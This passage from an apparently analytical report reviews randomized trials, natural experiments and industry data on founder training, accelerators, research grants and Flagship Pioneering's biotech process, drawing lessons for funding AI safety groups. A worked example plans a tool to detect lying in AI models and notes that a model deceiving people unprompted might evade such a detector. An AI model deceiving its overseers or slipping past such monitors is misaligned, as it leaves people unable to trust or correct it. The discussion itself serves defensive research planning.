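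The later trials are larger than the first but not independent of it, because three researchers worked on both papers. FORRT's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists the 2024 paper as the only replication and marks it as successful, even though the increase in pivots did not recur. Camuffo and colleagues describe all four trials as pre-registered, but the registry's citation for the first, Camuffo, Gambardella and Spina (2020), *A Scientific Approach to Decision-Making*, is dated four years after the trial. The researchers may therefore have filed or revised the entry after they knew the results.

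The founders reported their own outcomes by telephone, for up to 16 months in Italy but only nine in London. The interviewers rated how scientifically each founder made decisions on a scale from 0 to 5, and the training raised this score by only 0.32 points. If the training affected closures only by changing how founders made decisions, a one-point increase in the score would raise the chance of closing by 28 percentage points. But the training could also have affected closures in other ways, for instance by making founders more pessimistic.

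*Insights from 132 Startups on the Real Driver of Success* (2026) describes a newer paper in the journal *Research Policy*. Over 64 weeks, founders with the scientific training increasingly recruited people with managerial and industry experience, rather than relying mainly on technical cofounders or people they already knew. The paper covers the same number of startups as the 2018 Turin trial, so it is probably a new analysis of that trial.

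### Why trained founders drop more ideas

The VoxEU article explains part of the effect with an example in which a founder must spend €1.15 on an idea that could return −€1, €1 or €3. The founder can close the business instead of taking the €1 loss, so the worst outcome counts as zero. An untrained founder who gives the three outcomes probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% values the idea at €1.25 and invests. A trained founder might expect the same average return but be surer of it, with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. That founder values the idea at €1.10 and drops it.

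Trained founders are right only if extreme outcomes are as rare as they predict. The article acknowledges that a naive founder might produce a breakthrough by pursuing an idea whose best outcome is more likely than a trained founder would predict. A safety research group that learned this method might drop the long shots that its donors most wanted it to try.

Camuffo and colleagues add a second mechanism, which they call methodic doubt. Founders who have to write down why their business should work realize their theory could be wrong, so they want stronger evidence before they commit.

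More closures are an improvement only if most of the ideas are bad. In slides published by the Innovation Growth Lab, one of the researchers predicted that the method would lead to fewer closures among ideas likely to be profitable, but he expected more closures in practice because about 84% of American startups fail within seven years. A safety organization would need its own estimate of how many research ideas in its area are worth pursuing.

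### Whether the abandoned ideas were weak

Training could also increase closures by making founders too critical. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) examined this possibility among the 382 founders in the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. The founders repeatedly estimated how much their projects were worth and how likely they were to close them. Among those who eventually closed their projects, treated founders had lowered their estimates of the projects' worth earlier. This suggests that they had changed their minds about the idea rather than simply run out of money.

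If the training had made founders too critical, the projects they dropped should have been better than the ones the control group dropped. Coali and colleagues compared these projects by whether they had attracted outside funding and by how experts scored them. The treated founders' dropped projects were not significantly better on either measure. This is only moderately reassuring, because expert scores may be a poor guide to quality, as the venture capital partners' scores barely predicted returns, and a comparison of so few dropped projects could easily miss a modest difference.

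The follow-up about five years later is more convincing. By then, the control group had closed more of its projects than the treated group. The treated founders had launched ventures from a larger share of their projects and had come up with more new ideas. The training seems mainly to have brought forward closures that would have happened anyway.

For a research organization, earlier closures may matter more than higher revenue. Such an organization may have nothing to sell, and a loyal donor may fund a weak project for years unless the researchers decide to stop.

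However, a research organization would struggle to know whether it was stopping the right projects, because nobody finds out what an abandoned line of research would have produced. A rise in closures could mean researchers had learned to recognize weak ideas, or had become impatient with difficult ones. A funder could continue supporting a few randomly chosen rejected projects and ask outside reviewers to compare their results with those of projects that passed. This would catch some mistakes, but the funder would still rely on the reviewers to recognize good work.

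### Firms whose plans were still unsettled

New organizations may also look worse for a while after this kind of training. In *Making business model decisions like scientists*, Novelli and Spina (2024) studied 261 UK firms over nine months. The number of firms, study length and government grant all match the London trial, so this appears to be a closer look at the same firms. Both groups learned the same planning tools and ways of collecting data, but only the treated group learned to use them to develop and test a theory of the business.

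Novelli and Spina measured how settled each founder considered the firm's business model, meaning how unlikely the founder thought a radical change was. Treated firms performed better than control firms when their models were settled, but worse when they were unsettled. Founders with settled plans could use the method to refine them, which quickly improved performance. The others began to question basic choices and became more uncertain about what to do. FMG (2022), a research group at the London School of Economics, published slides with early estimates of the effects on employment and revenue, which ranged from −9% to +51% depending on the outcome and on how developed the firm was.

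Novelli and Spina think the control firms with unsettled plans did better at first because they seized opportunities without checking them, and that this advantage may not last. Nine months is too short to find out. A new safety organization is also likely to have unsettled plans. If its funder paid for this training and reviewed the organization after nine months, the funder might see little progress and withdraw, even if the founders had been right to rethink their plans.

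### The dispute over customer tests

Felin, Gambardella, Stern and Zenger argued in *Lean startup and the business model* (2020) that quick customer tests favor small ideas whose value is easy to observe. As Coali and colleagues summarize it, the paper compares a founder without a theory to someone who looks for lost keys only under a lamppost, and a founder with a theory to someone with a flashlight who can look in places others would not think of. Gambardella is also one of the researchers behind the trials, so he is not a neutral critic of the competing method.

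A defender of lean startup could reply that Ries also tells founders to begin with their assumptions. The criticism seems to fit founders who survey customers and build whatever they ask for better than it fits the method in his book. Having a theory doesn't guarantee larger ideas either. One treated founder in the London trial, who sold consumer electronics, ran a good test, but only of how to advertise. He theorized that customers care about solving a problem, not about technical details, so he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices, and these sold much better than the others.

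*Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches more directly in a trial with agribusiness founders in Tanzania. Some founders learned to collect evidence, and others learned to develop a theory before collecting it. According to Coali and colleagues, the founders who also learned to develop a theory performed better in the short term. When they pivoted, they changed the core of the business and its operations together. This supports teaching founders to develop a theory, but the VoxEU article raises a similar worry that the scientific approach itself might lead founders to pursue only ideas they can assess with it. The treated founders in Italy did generate more new ideas than the control group, though this doesn't show that the ideas were more ambitious.

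Two observational studies offer weaker evidence, because the method was not randomly assigned. Leatherbee and Katila (2020) studied science teams in I-Corps, a US government program that teaches researchers to look for commercial uses of their work. Coali and colleagues report that teams that used lean startup methods had positive outcomes over the following 18 months. I-Corps teams resemble safety researchers more closely than tattoo startups do, but they were also looking for customers, and the teams that adopted the method may have been more capable or more committed from the start.

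*Experimentation and Startup Performance*, by Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, examines startups that use A/B testing. Companies choose whether to run these tests, and those that do may already have better engineers and more users. A/B testing works best when a company can count the purchases or clicks of many people. A safety group that advises six AI companies would learn very little by sending a different version of its report to three of them.

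### Planning an interpretability tool

A research team can use much of the same procedure if it keeps track of the assumptions it can't test. Suppose four researchers want to spend a year, or about 200 person-weeks, building an interpretability tool that examines the calculations inside an AI model for signs that the model is lying. Before they start, they list what has to be true for the tool to be useful and estimate how likely each assumption is to be false. They then rank the assumptions by risk and look for the easiest way to test each one. The figures in this example are invented.

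| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Cheapest test | Cost (person-weeks) | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool will catch kinds of lies that it was not built on | 60% | Build a crude detector for one freely available model and try it on two new kinds of lies | 4 | It catches 70% of the lies and flags at most 5% of honest answers |
| Reading the model's answers is not enough to catch the lies | 40% | Ask a second model to find the lies from the text alone | 1 | The second model misses at least 30% of them |
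| AI companies will use the warnings | 40% | Show safety staff at two companies 20 warnings written by hand | 2 | One company agrees to try the tool on its own model |
| The tool will be fast enough to check every answer | 10% | Time the main calculation on one model | 1 | It slows the model by no more than 10% |
| Catching these lies will make serious harm less likely | Unknown | None | None | The funder's judgment |

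The first assumption is the riskiest, but its test also takes the most work, so the team should not begin there. If the tests are reliable and independent, and one failure is enough to end the project, the team can minimize the expected work by dividing each assumption's chance of failure by the person-weeks needed to test it, then starting with the highest result. It would first have the second model read the answers (0.40), then talk to the companies (0.20), build the crude detector (0.15) and time the calculation (0.10). This order would take an average of 3.8 person-weeks before the team failed a test or passed all four, compared with 5.0 if it tested the assumptions in order of risk. The chance of passing all four is only about 13%, so the team has good reason to run the tests before committing 200 person-weeks.

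The researchers might allow themselves one pivot. For example, if the second model catches nearly all the lies by reading the answers, they could work on improving that method instead, with a new list of assumptions and tests. The project ends after a second failure, or after 16 person-weeks of work without passing every test on the current list. They send the thresholds and this stop rule to their funder before the first test, so that they can't quietly lower the standard after a disappointing result.

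Inkdome's founders could interview the people who might use their service, but researchers testing a tool for detecting a model's lies have few confirmed examples of the lies that worry them most. They know which answers in their tests are lies because they told the model to give false answers to questions with known answers. A model that deceived people without such instructions might work differently inside, and a tool that had passed every test could miss the deception.

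A failed test can also be misleading, because a crude detector may miss lies that a better one would catch. The team will probably never learn whether this happened, since it will have stopped working on the idea. It can at least publish the failed result with its code and test questions, so that another group with a better method can try again.

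## Natural experiments on accelerators, grants and research funding

The Italian and British trials assigned founders to courses at random. Accelerators and grantmakers choose whom they help, and few would choose by lottery, so economists look for natural experiments, where a rule or an accident leads to similar organizations being treated differently. Their studies suggest that a few accelerators help startups a great deal while many have no effect or do harm, and that a small first grant can achieve more than a large second one.

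### How a cut-off separates help from selection

Suppose an accelerator scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Three years later, 55% of the startups it admitted are still operating, compared with 30% of those it rejected. Some of this 25-point gap may come from the program, and some from the accelerator picking stronger startups. Comparing only the startups that scored 70 or 71 with those that scored 68 or 69 helps separate the two effects. Judges can't reliably tell these startups apart, so the two groups should be about equally good, but only one of them went through the program. If 46% of the startups just above the line survived and 42% of those just below it did, the program raised survival by about 4 points, and most of the other 21 points probably come from selection.

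Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if applicants can't adjust their scores to land above the line. Researchers check for signs of such manipulation, such as an unusually large number of applicants who score exactly 70, or a sudden jump at the line in how much money applicants had already raised. The estimate also applies only to applicants near the line. The program might help much stronger or weaker teams more or less than it helps these applicants.

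In practice, some applicants above the line decline their places and some below it get in, so researchers divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in participation. If startups just above the line are 4 percentage points more likely to survive and 50 points more likely to have taken part than those just below it, the estimated effect of taking part is 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 points. The division also magnifies random error, so the estimate is imprecise when participation differs little between the two groups.

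### Money and desks, or schooling

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, used two such lines to study Start-Up Chile, an accelerator that the Chilean government launched in 2010 to attract founders from around the world. Each startup got about $40,000 and six months of shared office space without giving up any equity. Three to five outside judges scored each application, and the program usually took the top 100.

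Two months into the program, participants could pitch for a place in what the researchers call the entrepreneurship school. At monthly half-hour meetings with staff, industry experts and other founders, the school's startups set their own goals and had to account for their progress. The school also introduced these startups to prominent visitors, and the program advertised the startups on its website.

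Comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off, at about rank 100, gives an estimate of the effect of the money and desk space. The data cover 3,258 applicants in seven rounds. Among all applicants, the 616 participants were 5.6% more likely than the others to raise money afterwards. Near the cut-off, the estimated effects on fundraising, staff and survival changed in size and sign with the details of the calculation, and none was clearly different from zero. The two comparisons may differ because the selected applicants were already more likely to raise money, although the money and desk space may also help typical participants more than those near the cut-off.

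This is not strong evidence that cash is useless. Ranking above Start-Up Chile's cutoff raised a startup's chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. Estimating the effect of taking part therefore means dividing the difference in survival across the cutoff by 0.17, which multiplies both the difference and its random error by about six.

The school had a sharper admission cutoff. Staff generally turned down startups with a pitch score below 3.6, although they had never announced this rule. The school accepted 8% of startups that scored between 3.1 and 3.5, and 54% of those that scored between 3.6 and 4.0. Among 276 competitors, 59 of which attended, schooling raised the chance of getting more funding by 21%. It also roughly tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. It had no detectable effect on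 survival. These outcomes were measured up to 4.75 years after the startups entered the program.

In the plain comparison, the school's estimated effect on the chance of funding was only 9.1%. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee think startups near the cutoff had the most to learn, because those with the best pitches already had many of the skills the school taught.

Only 59 startups attended the school, so the results are fragile. For two of the six main results, removing a single startup pushed the p-value from just under 0.10 to above it. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research. The study can't separate the effect of what founders learned from the effect of the program's publicity. A safety incubator could copy the monthly meetings cheaply, but if publicity produced the gains, copying the school would help safety groups raise donations without improving their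 research.

### Whether accelerators teach or merely select

Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019), in *Do Accelerators Work?*, studied programs that invest in startups for a return, as Y Combinator does. They used confidential records on four groups of startups that applied to three well-regarded American accelerators in 2011 and 2012. Out of more than 3,100 applicants, they compared 45 that got in with 217 that were narrowly rejected.

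These accelerators did not rank the startups they almost accepted, so the researchers could not compare startups just above and below a cutoff score. They estimated each startup's chance of admission from traits such as its founders' education and work history and its web traffic. They then gave more weight to startups whose admission result was unlikely. A rejected startup with a 50% chance of admission counts twice, while one with a 10% chance counts 1.1 times. An accepted startup with a 10% chance counts ten times. The weights make accepted and rejected startups more alike, but only in traits that the researchers could measure.

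The table shows the estimated effect of taking part. The letters stand for accelerators that the researchers agreed not to name.

| Accelerator and year | Still operating or acquired (percentage points) | At least 11 employees (percentage points) | Money raised afterwards | Web traffic after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 2012 | +26.1 | +75.4 | +171% | +917% |
| E, 2012 | +31.5 | +30.5 | +47% | +705% |
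| X, 2012 | +34.5 | No clear effect | +47% | +88% |
| E, 2011 | +20.8 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −33% |

Effects this large probably include some selection. One director described a seven-and-a-half-hour meeting that ended at three in the morning, which suggests that the last candidates were hard to tell apart. But having a founder who had previously raised venture capital increased a finalist's chance of admission from 14% to 69%. The researchers adjusted for this, but the directors may have noticed other signs of quality missing from the records. The calculation also uses only four accepted groups and four rejected ones, so the results are less certain than their p-values suggest.

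An accelerator could help a startup by teaching it something or by lending it a reputation. Hallen and colleagues found that teams with an experienced founder gained more than other teams, raising a further 89% in later funding on top of the ordinary gain from taking part. The researchers reasoned that these teams should gain less if reputation were the main benefit, because reputation matters most to startups with little else to show investors. They also interviewed more than 70 founders, directors and mentors at eight accelerators, and concluded that startups learn by consulting many outsiders within a short time. This evidence favors teaching, but experienced founders might also make better use of introductions to investors.

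Other data also suggest that experienced founders gain the most. Strategic Management Explorer summarizes a study of 6,723 startups in 281 accelerators. In the year after the program, startups whose founders had extensive knowledge and experience had four times the revenue growth and twelve times the employment growth of the others. A safety incubator that recruits researchers straight from university should not expect the gains that accelerators produce for people who have already run companies.

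Accelerators can also help founders give up sooner. Yu (2020), in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with about 900 similar companies that had not attended one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money before doing so. A separate comparison with rejected applicants supported these findings. Yu concludes that feedback in the accelerators helped founders learn sooner how good their companies were.

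Yu's result may be compatible with the higher survival that Hallen and colleagues found, because the two studies cover different programs and use different comparison groups. A single accelerator could also produce both effects if it led its weakest startups to close early and helped more of the middling ones stay open. The survival rate of a program's graduates is therefore hard to interpret on its own, since a high rate might mean that the program strengthened its groups or that it never told the weak ones to stop.

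Baek and Hegde's *Beyond Demo Day* (2026), the largest study so far, covers about 750,000 American startups and 329 accelerators. It estimates each accelerator's effect with a method that education researchers use to measure how much each teacher improves pupils' results, after adjusting for differences between pupils. Baek and Hegde found that stronger startups are more likely to enter accelerators and to end up in the better ones. Even so, most accelerators leave their startups worse off than if they had not joined one. NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value* puts the share at about 60–80%, and lists distraction, lost equity and pressure for short-term results among the drawbacks of joining. A small group of accelerators produces large gains in funding, employment, revenue and acquisitions, and is also more likely to speed up the closure of weak startups.

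Baek and Hegde could adjust only for differences they could observe, although they also checked their estimates against one large accelerator's records of its applicants. Hegde founded and directs Endless Frontier Labs, which NYU Stern names among the high performers alongside Y Combinator and Techstars. He therefore has an interest in part of the ranking, but no obvious interest in finding that most accelerators do harm.

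Chan, Patel and Phan studied 1,442 startups from 117 accelerators in 22 countries, and attribute only 11–14% of the variation in funding and 3% of the variation in employee growth to the accelerator. An AI safety incubator therefore can't assume that copying Y Combinator's calendar will produce the same results. It would have to find out whether it is among the minority of programs that help startups, which requires records of the applicants it turned down.

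### What founders do with a bad score

Faster closure makes sense if founders respond to criticism. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) tested whether they do, using records on 4,328 young companies that had pitched to judges in 87 US competitions. Companies in 34 of the competitions privately learned their rank after each round, while those in the other 53 learned only whether they had won or lost.

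Low-ranked losers are more likely to close than high-ranked ones even if neither know their ranks, because they are usually weaker companies. Howell therefore measured the gap in closure rates between low-ranked and high-ranked losers, both in competitions where companies learned their ranks and in competitions where they didn't. If the gap is wider where companies learned their ranks, the difference should be the effect of learning that they ranked low.

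Bad news made founders more likely to quit. It lowered the chance that a company still had an employee besides its founder in August 2016 by about eight percentage points. Since about 66% of companies were abandoned on average, bad news raised the abandonment rate by roughly 13%, mostly within six months. Howell's May 2017 draft had reported an effect of 26% from 96 competitions, so the size of the estimate depends on the data and methods.

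Founders paid less attention to their rank when there were few judges or when the judges' scores varied widely. Women were more than twice as responsive to their rank as men, and companies that had not yet incorporated or raised outside money also responded more. An incubator could therefore rank ideas before the founders register an organization and hire staff, when stopping is easier. But founders could reasonably ignore a low average score from judges who disagreed.

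Howell also checked whether quitting was a mistake. The judges' ranks predicted later funding, employment and acquisitions. None of the low-ranked companies that never learned their rank became highly successful, so their founders would have lost little by quitting earlier.

SSTI, an American organization that reports on innovation policy, describes a field experiment by Wagner in which some of 88 companies in an accelerator received written feedback on their business plans. Wagner believes the feedback helped companies last longer, judging by whether they were still active online four years later. Founders can learn from written comments what to fix, and not just where they stand, so such comments may have the opposite effect on survival from a low rank.

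### Which ventures experts can judge

A funder that wants to rank safety groups needs to know whether expert judgment is accurate. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2019), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, had 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives assess 537 ventures from short written summaries. The experts never met the founders, who did not see the assessments, so a low score could not cause a venture to fail by discouraging its founders.

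The experts could pick out the better ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, even after the researchers controlled for the facts stated in the summaries. They could not do so for consumer websites or business software. In an earlier version of the paper, Scott and colleagues trace the successful predictions to research-heavy ventures with a written record of the knowledge they already had. Scientific training and industry experience were not critical to the experts' success.

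The partners at the venture capital firm that Kerr and colleagues studied were poor at predicting returns, but the quality of a technical idea may be easier to judge on paper than the future popularity of an app, which is encouraging for funders of research-heavy teams. A safety funder could ask for a short description of the method and the results so far, and have several reviewers score it before anyone meets the founders. This would also prevent founders from hiding a weak research plan behind a confident interview.

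But the experts were predicting commercial success, which requires a new medical device to work and hospitals to buy it. Reviewers of a proposal to detect deception in AI models may be able to judge whether the experiment will work, but the study doesn't show that they could predict whether the result would prevent harm. Many safety groups also build software, and the study has no evidence that experts can predict which software people will adopt.

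A safety funder still has to choose its reviewers carefully, despite the finding that specialist knowledge wasn't critical. A business executive may understand what makes a medical device sell without knowing much biology, but someone who doesn't know why AI might be dangerous would have trouble judging whether a safety proposal addresses the danger.

### Small first grants and large second ones

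American energy research grants are more comparable to philanthropy, because the government takes no shares in return. The Small Business Innovation Research program funds research at small companies in two phases. According to Howell, a company first receives $150,000 for early testing and, a year after winning that grant, may apply for $1 million for later demonstration.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) uses the US Department of Energy's rankings of grant applicants to compare companies just above and just below the cut-off for funding. The sample includes more than 5,000 applicants between 1983 and 2013, according to Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada*. The detailed rankings cover 1995 to 2013 and come from two offices, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and one for fossil energy, according to the Department of Energy (2019).

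The first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An early draft, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, estimates a rise from 10% to 19%. At $150,000 per grant, that is about eleven grants, or $1.7 million, for each additional company that raised venture capital. The grants also increased revenue and patenting. The National Academies report a rise of at least 30% in a company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

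Howell thinks it unlikely that the grants worked by showing investors that the government approved of the winners. The grants did more for companies that had trouble raising money, as one would expect if the cash itself mattered. In Chile, by contrast, cash and a desk had no detectable effect. The energy companies needed money for research, so they may be a better guide than the Chilean companies to what a safety laboratory would do with a grant.

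The $1 million grant did much less. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that its only measurable effect was a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40% of the companies that won a first grant never applied for the second. Howell found evidence of adverse selection, meaning that companies with better prospects tended not to apply.

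The department could have made six first grants for the price of one second grant, with $100,000 left over. For a safety funder, the energy results support generous first grants for experiments more clearly than they support ending philanthropic funding after one round. The funder's best grantees usually couldn't turn to venture capitalists, so they would be more likely to apply for a second grant and might have to close without it.

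### Many small bets or a few long ones

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied how investors changed their behavior when startups could rent computing power instead of buying servers. They compared industries where this made starting a company much cheaper with industries where it made little difference. Where starting a company became much cheaper, investors moved toward making small investments in many startups, supervising them lightly and abandoning more of them.

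Ewens and his coauthors argue that this approach also moved investment away from complicated technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. A safety funder that made fifty small grants for theoretical work on future AI systems might similarly receive interesting first drafts but have no good basis for choosing among them.

Long grants give researchers years before anyone judges their results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tests whether tolerating early failure brings the gains that Manso's theory predicts among biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gives its scientists long appointments, freedom to change direction and some tolerance of early failure. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, generally pays for defined projects with shorter review cycles.

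The study compared Hughes scientists with government-funded scientists who had similar records, before and after the Hughes appointments began. After their appointments, the Hughes scientists published more highly cited papers and moved further into new topics. They also had more failures, meaning papers cited less than their earlier work. A funder who wants more breakthroughs should expect more disappointing papers too, and should not treat them as proof that the researchers have become lazy.

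The study did not compare scientists just above and below a selection cut-off, so the institute may have chosen people whose promise did not show in their publication records. Its scientists also gained money and prestige as well as time. They had already proved themselves, whereas a new safety organization may have no record at all. The study therefore supports long funding for researchers with strong past work more than it supports five-year funding for founders with no research record.

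### Which outcomes a safety research group has

The studies mostly measured success in ways that suit companies. The table sorts these measures by whether they apply to a nonprofit that gives its research away.

| Outcome | Does it exist for a safety research group? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Yes | Somebody is still willing to pay, perhaps out of loyalty |
| Closure, and money spent before it | Yes | How fast and how cheaply the group stopped, but not whether it should have |
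| Number of employees | Yes | Mostly how much money the group has raised |
| Further funding | Yes, as donations | What donors think of the group |
| Highly cited papers | Yes | Other researchers use or discuss the work |
| Cited patents | Rarely | Little, because the group has few reasons to patent |
| Web traffic | Yes | Attention, which may not come from anyone who builds or regulates AI |
| Revenue | Usually not | Nothing, unless the group also sells a service |
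| Valuation, or sale of the company | No | Nothing, because nobody can buy shares |

Citations are the closest measure of the research itself. But researchers in a small field can cite one another generously, and a test that an AI company uses every week may get fewer citations than a provocative essay. Closures are easier to count, but a closure is good only if the group's work was weak.

A safety program could still run a cut-off study on survival, closure and citations. It would have to score all applicants before choosing among them, keep the scores, and follow the groups just below the cut-off as carefully as those just above it. The main difficulty is sample size. The program would need about 90 groups on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. An incubator that takes ten teams a round would need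 nine rounds, even if every team it accepted had scored just above the cut-off. Several incubators could reach that sample sooner by pooling their records.

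## How biotech firms create companies, and what industry data show

An incubator that admits ten teams at a time could need years to learn whether it helps them. Biotech has a longer record, and it resembles safety research more than most startup work does, because a drug company may spend ten years on science before it has anything to sell. Drug companies also have to test their products on patients, and bad trial results are hard to dismiss. Flagship Pioneering, the venture studio that created the vaccine maker Moderna, rejects most of its ideas before building companies around them. Several companies that passed its early tests have still failed in trials or run out of money.

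### From a question to a company

Flagship Pioneering's *Process* describes four stages and gives the number of projects that enter most of them each year. The costs and times in the table come from the firm's *Can Breakthrough Innovations Be Made Systematically?*, a 2019 interview of its founder, Noubar Afeyan, by Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School. All of these figures are the firm's own.

| Stage | What the team has to show | Projects a year | Time and cost |
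|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Somebody would benefit if the science worked, and experts can't find a fatal flaw | 80–100 | No laboratory work |
| ProtoCo (prototype company) | The central scientific claim survives experiments | 8–10 | 9–12 months, $1–1.5 million |
| NewCo (new company) | The technology can lead to a series of products | 6–8 | About two years, over $25 million |
| GrowthCo (growth company) | Outside investors and partners will pay for the work, and the products succeed | No figure | Mostly outside money |

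In an exploration, a small team describes a scientific advance that nobody has made, a product it would make possible, and the people who would benefit. The team writes several of these hypotheses so that its first idea doesn't limit the search, and shows them to academics and people in industry. If an expert points out that an idea breaks a law of physics or has already been done, the team revises or drops it. Afeyan sees no point in proving that something is possible before knowing whom it would help.

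A ProtoCo has six or seven people who try to disprove the idea in the laboratory, starting with the experiments most likely to end the project. Its small budget limits what Flagship can attempt. Afeyan rules out laser fusion and space flight because verifying anything in those fields would cost $100 million. The process therefore works only for ideas that have a cheap, decisive experiment, and much theoretical safety research has no such experiment.

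By the firm's published counts, about one exploration in ten becomes a ProtoCo, and about three ProtoCos in four become NewCos. But in *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for 'entrepreneuring'* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025), Afeyan says the firm creates about 15 ProtoCos a year, of which six or seven become companies. The laboratory stage may therefore eliminate either a quarter of the projects or more than half. Either way, the firm eliminates far more ideas through conversations with critics than through experiments, and a safety program could do the same at almost no cost.

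Stopping a ProtoCo is also cheap compared with continuing it. Fifteen ProtoCos cost between $15 million and $22.5 million in total, less than Flagship spends on one NewCo. This low cost makes the option to stop, which economists recommend, worth having.

Flagship gives each project a number instead of a name until it becomes a NewCo. Moderna began as LS18, the firm's eighteenth life sciences company. Afeyan says numbers make projects easier to kill. In Stanford eCorner's *A Process for Innovation* (2024), Margo Georgiadis, who heads a Flagship company, says the firm doesn't want people to fall in love with a project. The practice costs nothing to copy, but Flagship offers no comparison with projects named from the start.

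Job security probably matters more. Afeyan observes that an ordinary founder has everything invested in one company and will do whatever it takes to keep it going. Flagship's scientists can contribute to many companies while keeping the same employer, so they can criticize their own project without risking their jobs. Manso's model supports this combination of tolerating a worker's failure and still stopping the project.

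### Who owns the company and who runs it

The people who ran the exploration keep working on the project in the NewCo stage, with a Flagship partner in charge. Flagship handles hiring, finance and operations centrally so the team can concentrate on the science. When the company spins out, it gets a chief executive from outside.

These executives soon become insiders. Flagship Pioneering (2026) announced in January that Adrian Rawcliffe, formerly head of the cell therapy company Adaptimmune, would become both chief executive of Etiome and a "CEO-Partner" of Flagship. He succeeded Etiome's founding chief executive, a Flagship general partner. A new leader who didn't invent the idea may judge it more objectively, much as a new investor does at each round of venture funding, but one who is also a partner in the studio has less independence than a new investor.

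Flagship also keeps a much larger share of each company than an accelerator does. When Generate Biomedicines, which uses AI to design proteins, went public in February 2026, Reuters' *Les actions de Generate Biomedicines chutent de 6 %* reported that Afeyan would control 49% of the shares through Flagship. An owner with that much at stake has a strong reason to build good companies and to stop funding bad ones early. A charity incubator has no ownership stake in the organizations it starts, so this discipline has to come from its donors or its own rules.

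### What the early experiments missed

When Pisano asked for an example of the process, Afeyan chose Rubius Therapeutics. In 2013, a team explored whether red blood cells could work as a medicine. Experts gave many reasons why they couldn't. The team decided to grow red blood cells from stem cells and use a virus to make them produce a useful protein. In the ProtoCo stage, it tried about 50 different payloads and measured how much protein each cell contained, since a low yield would mean giving patients pints of cells instead of a milliliter. The cells passed these tests, and by the end of 2019 Rubius was about to treat its first patients.

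Rubius's cells did not produce good results against phenylketonuria, a rare genetic disease. The company switched to cancer, failed again and went out of business, according to *The Moderna COVID-19 vaccine was the ultimate home run for this biotech* (Confino, 2023). The early experiments had shown that Flagship could make the cells, but they could not show whether the cells would make anyone healthier. A safety method that works well on today's models has passed a similar early test.

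Internal criticism can also fail to catch poor laboratory work. Afeyan says there is nobody to fool except his own staff in a project's first two or three years, but that changes when a company seeks outside money. Laronde, another Flagship company, raised $440 million in 2021. Fierce Biotech's *Flagship-backed Sail Biomedicines lays off staff following review of organizational structure* reports that a later investigation by two news organizations found a "bad assay" (a faulty laboratory test) and poor note-taking in some of Laronde's key research. In 2023, Laronde merged with another Flagship company to form Sail Biomedicines.

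### How Flagship's companies have fared

Flagship's own totals are hard to interpret. Afeyan counted 118 companies in November 2025, and a year later Flagship Pioneering (2026) claimed more than 130 in a press release. The firm says it forms six to eight NewCos a year, which would not explain an increase of more than 12, so the larger total may include other kinds of venture.

Confino reports that 20 of the firm's companies went out of business between 2003 and August 2023, about a fifth of the hundred or so it had created. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 55% of venture-backed startups that lost money for their investors, because a company can lose money for its investors without closing, and Flagship drops its weakest projects before they count as companies. Mergers also hide some failures, since a count of closures might not include the merged companies. Wu (2026) reports in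 *Flagship blends three biotech startups to form Etcelera* that Flagship formed Etcelera in October 2026 by combining Etiome with two older companies, Cellarity and Empress Therapeutics. Rawcliffe, who had joined Etiome that January, leads the new company.

Georgiadis says that 30% of Flagship's companies have gone public, but going public is a poor measure of success. Rubius, Kaleido BioSciences and Codiak BioSciences all went public and later failed. Kaleido closed in 2022, and Codiak filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Afeyan blames fundraising conditions for all three failures, though he admits that the technology may also have contributed at Rubius. He attributes only a fourth closure, at Ohana BioSciences, to weak science. A founder has an obvious reason to blame fundraising conditions, and this explanation is hard to check because investors also stop funding a company when they lose confidence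 in its science.

The firm's companies had mixed fortunes in 2025 and 2026:

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Omega Therapeutics | Stopped its lead cancer program in late 2024 and announced in early 2025 that it would file for bankruptcy |
| Sail Biomedicines | Laid off 12 people in 2025, leaving 125 |
| Lila Sciences | Launched in March 2025 with $200 million to build AI for scientific research |
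| Tessera Therapeutics | Received $150 million from the drug company Regeneron in December 2025, then announced 90 layoffs the next month |
| Generate Biomedicines | Raised $400 million by going public in February 2026 |
| Etiome, Cellarity and Empress | Merged in October 2026 |

Bloomberg's *Flagship-Backed Generate Falls 21% After $400 Million US IPO* (2026) reports that Generate's shares ended their first day at $12.65, down from $16, which valued the company at $1.6 billion. Private investors had valued it at $1.45 billion in 2023.

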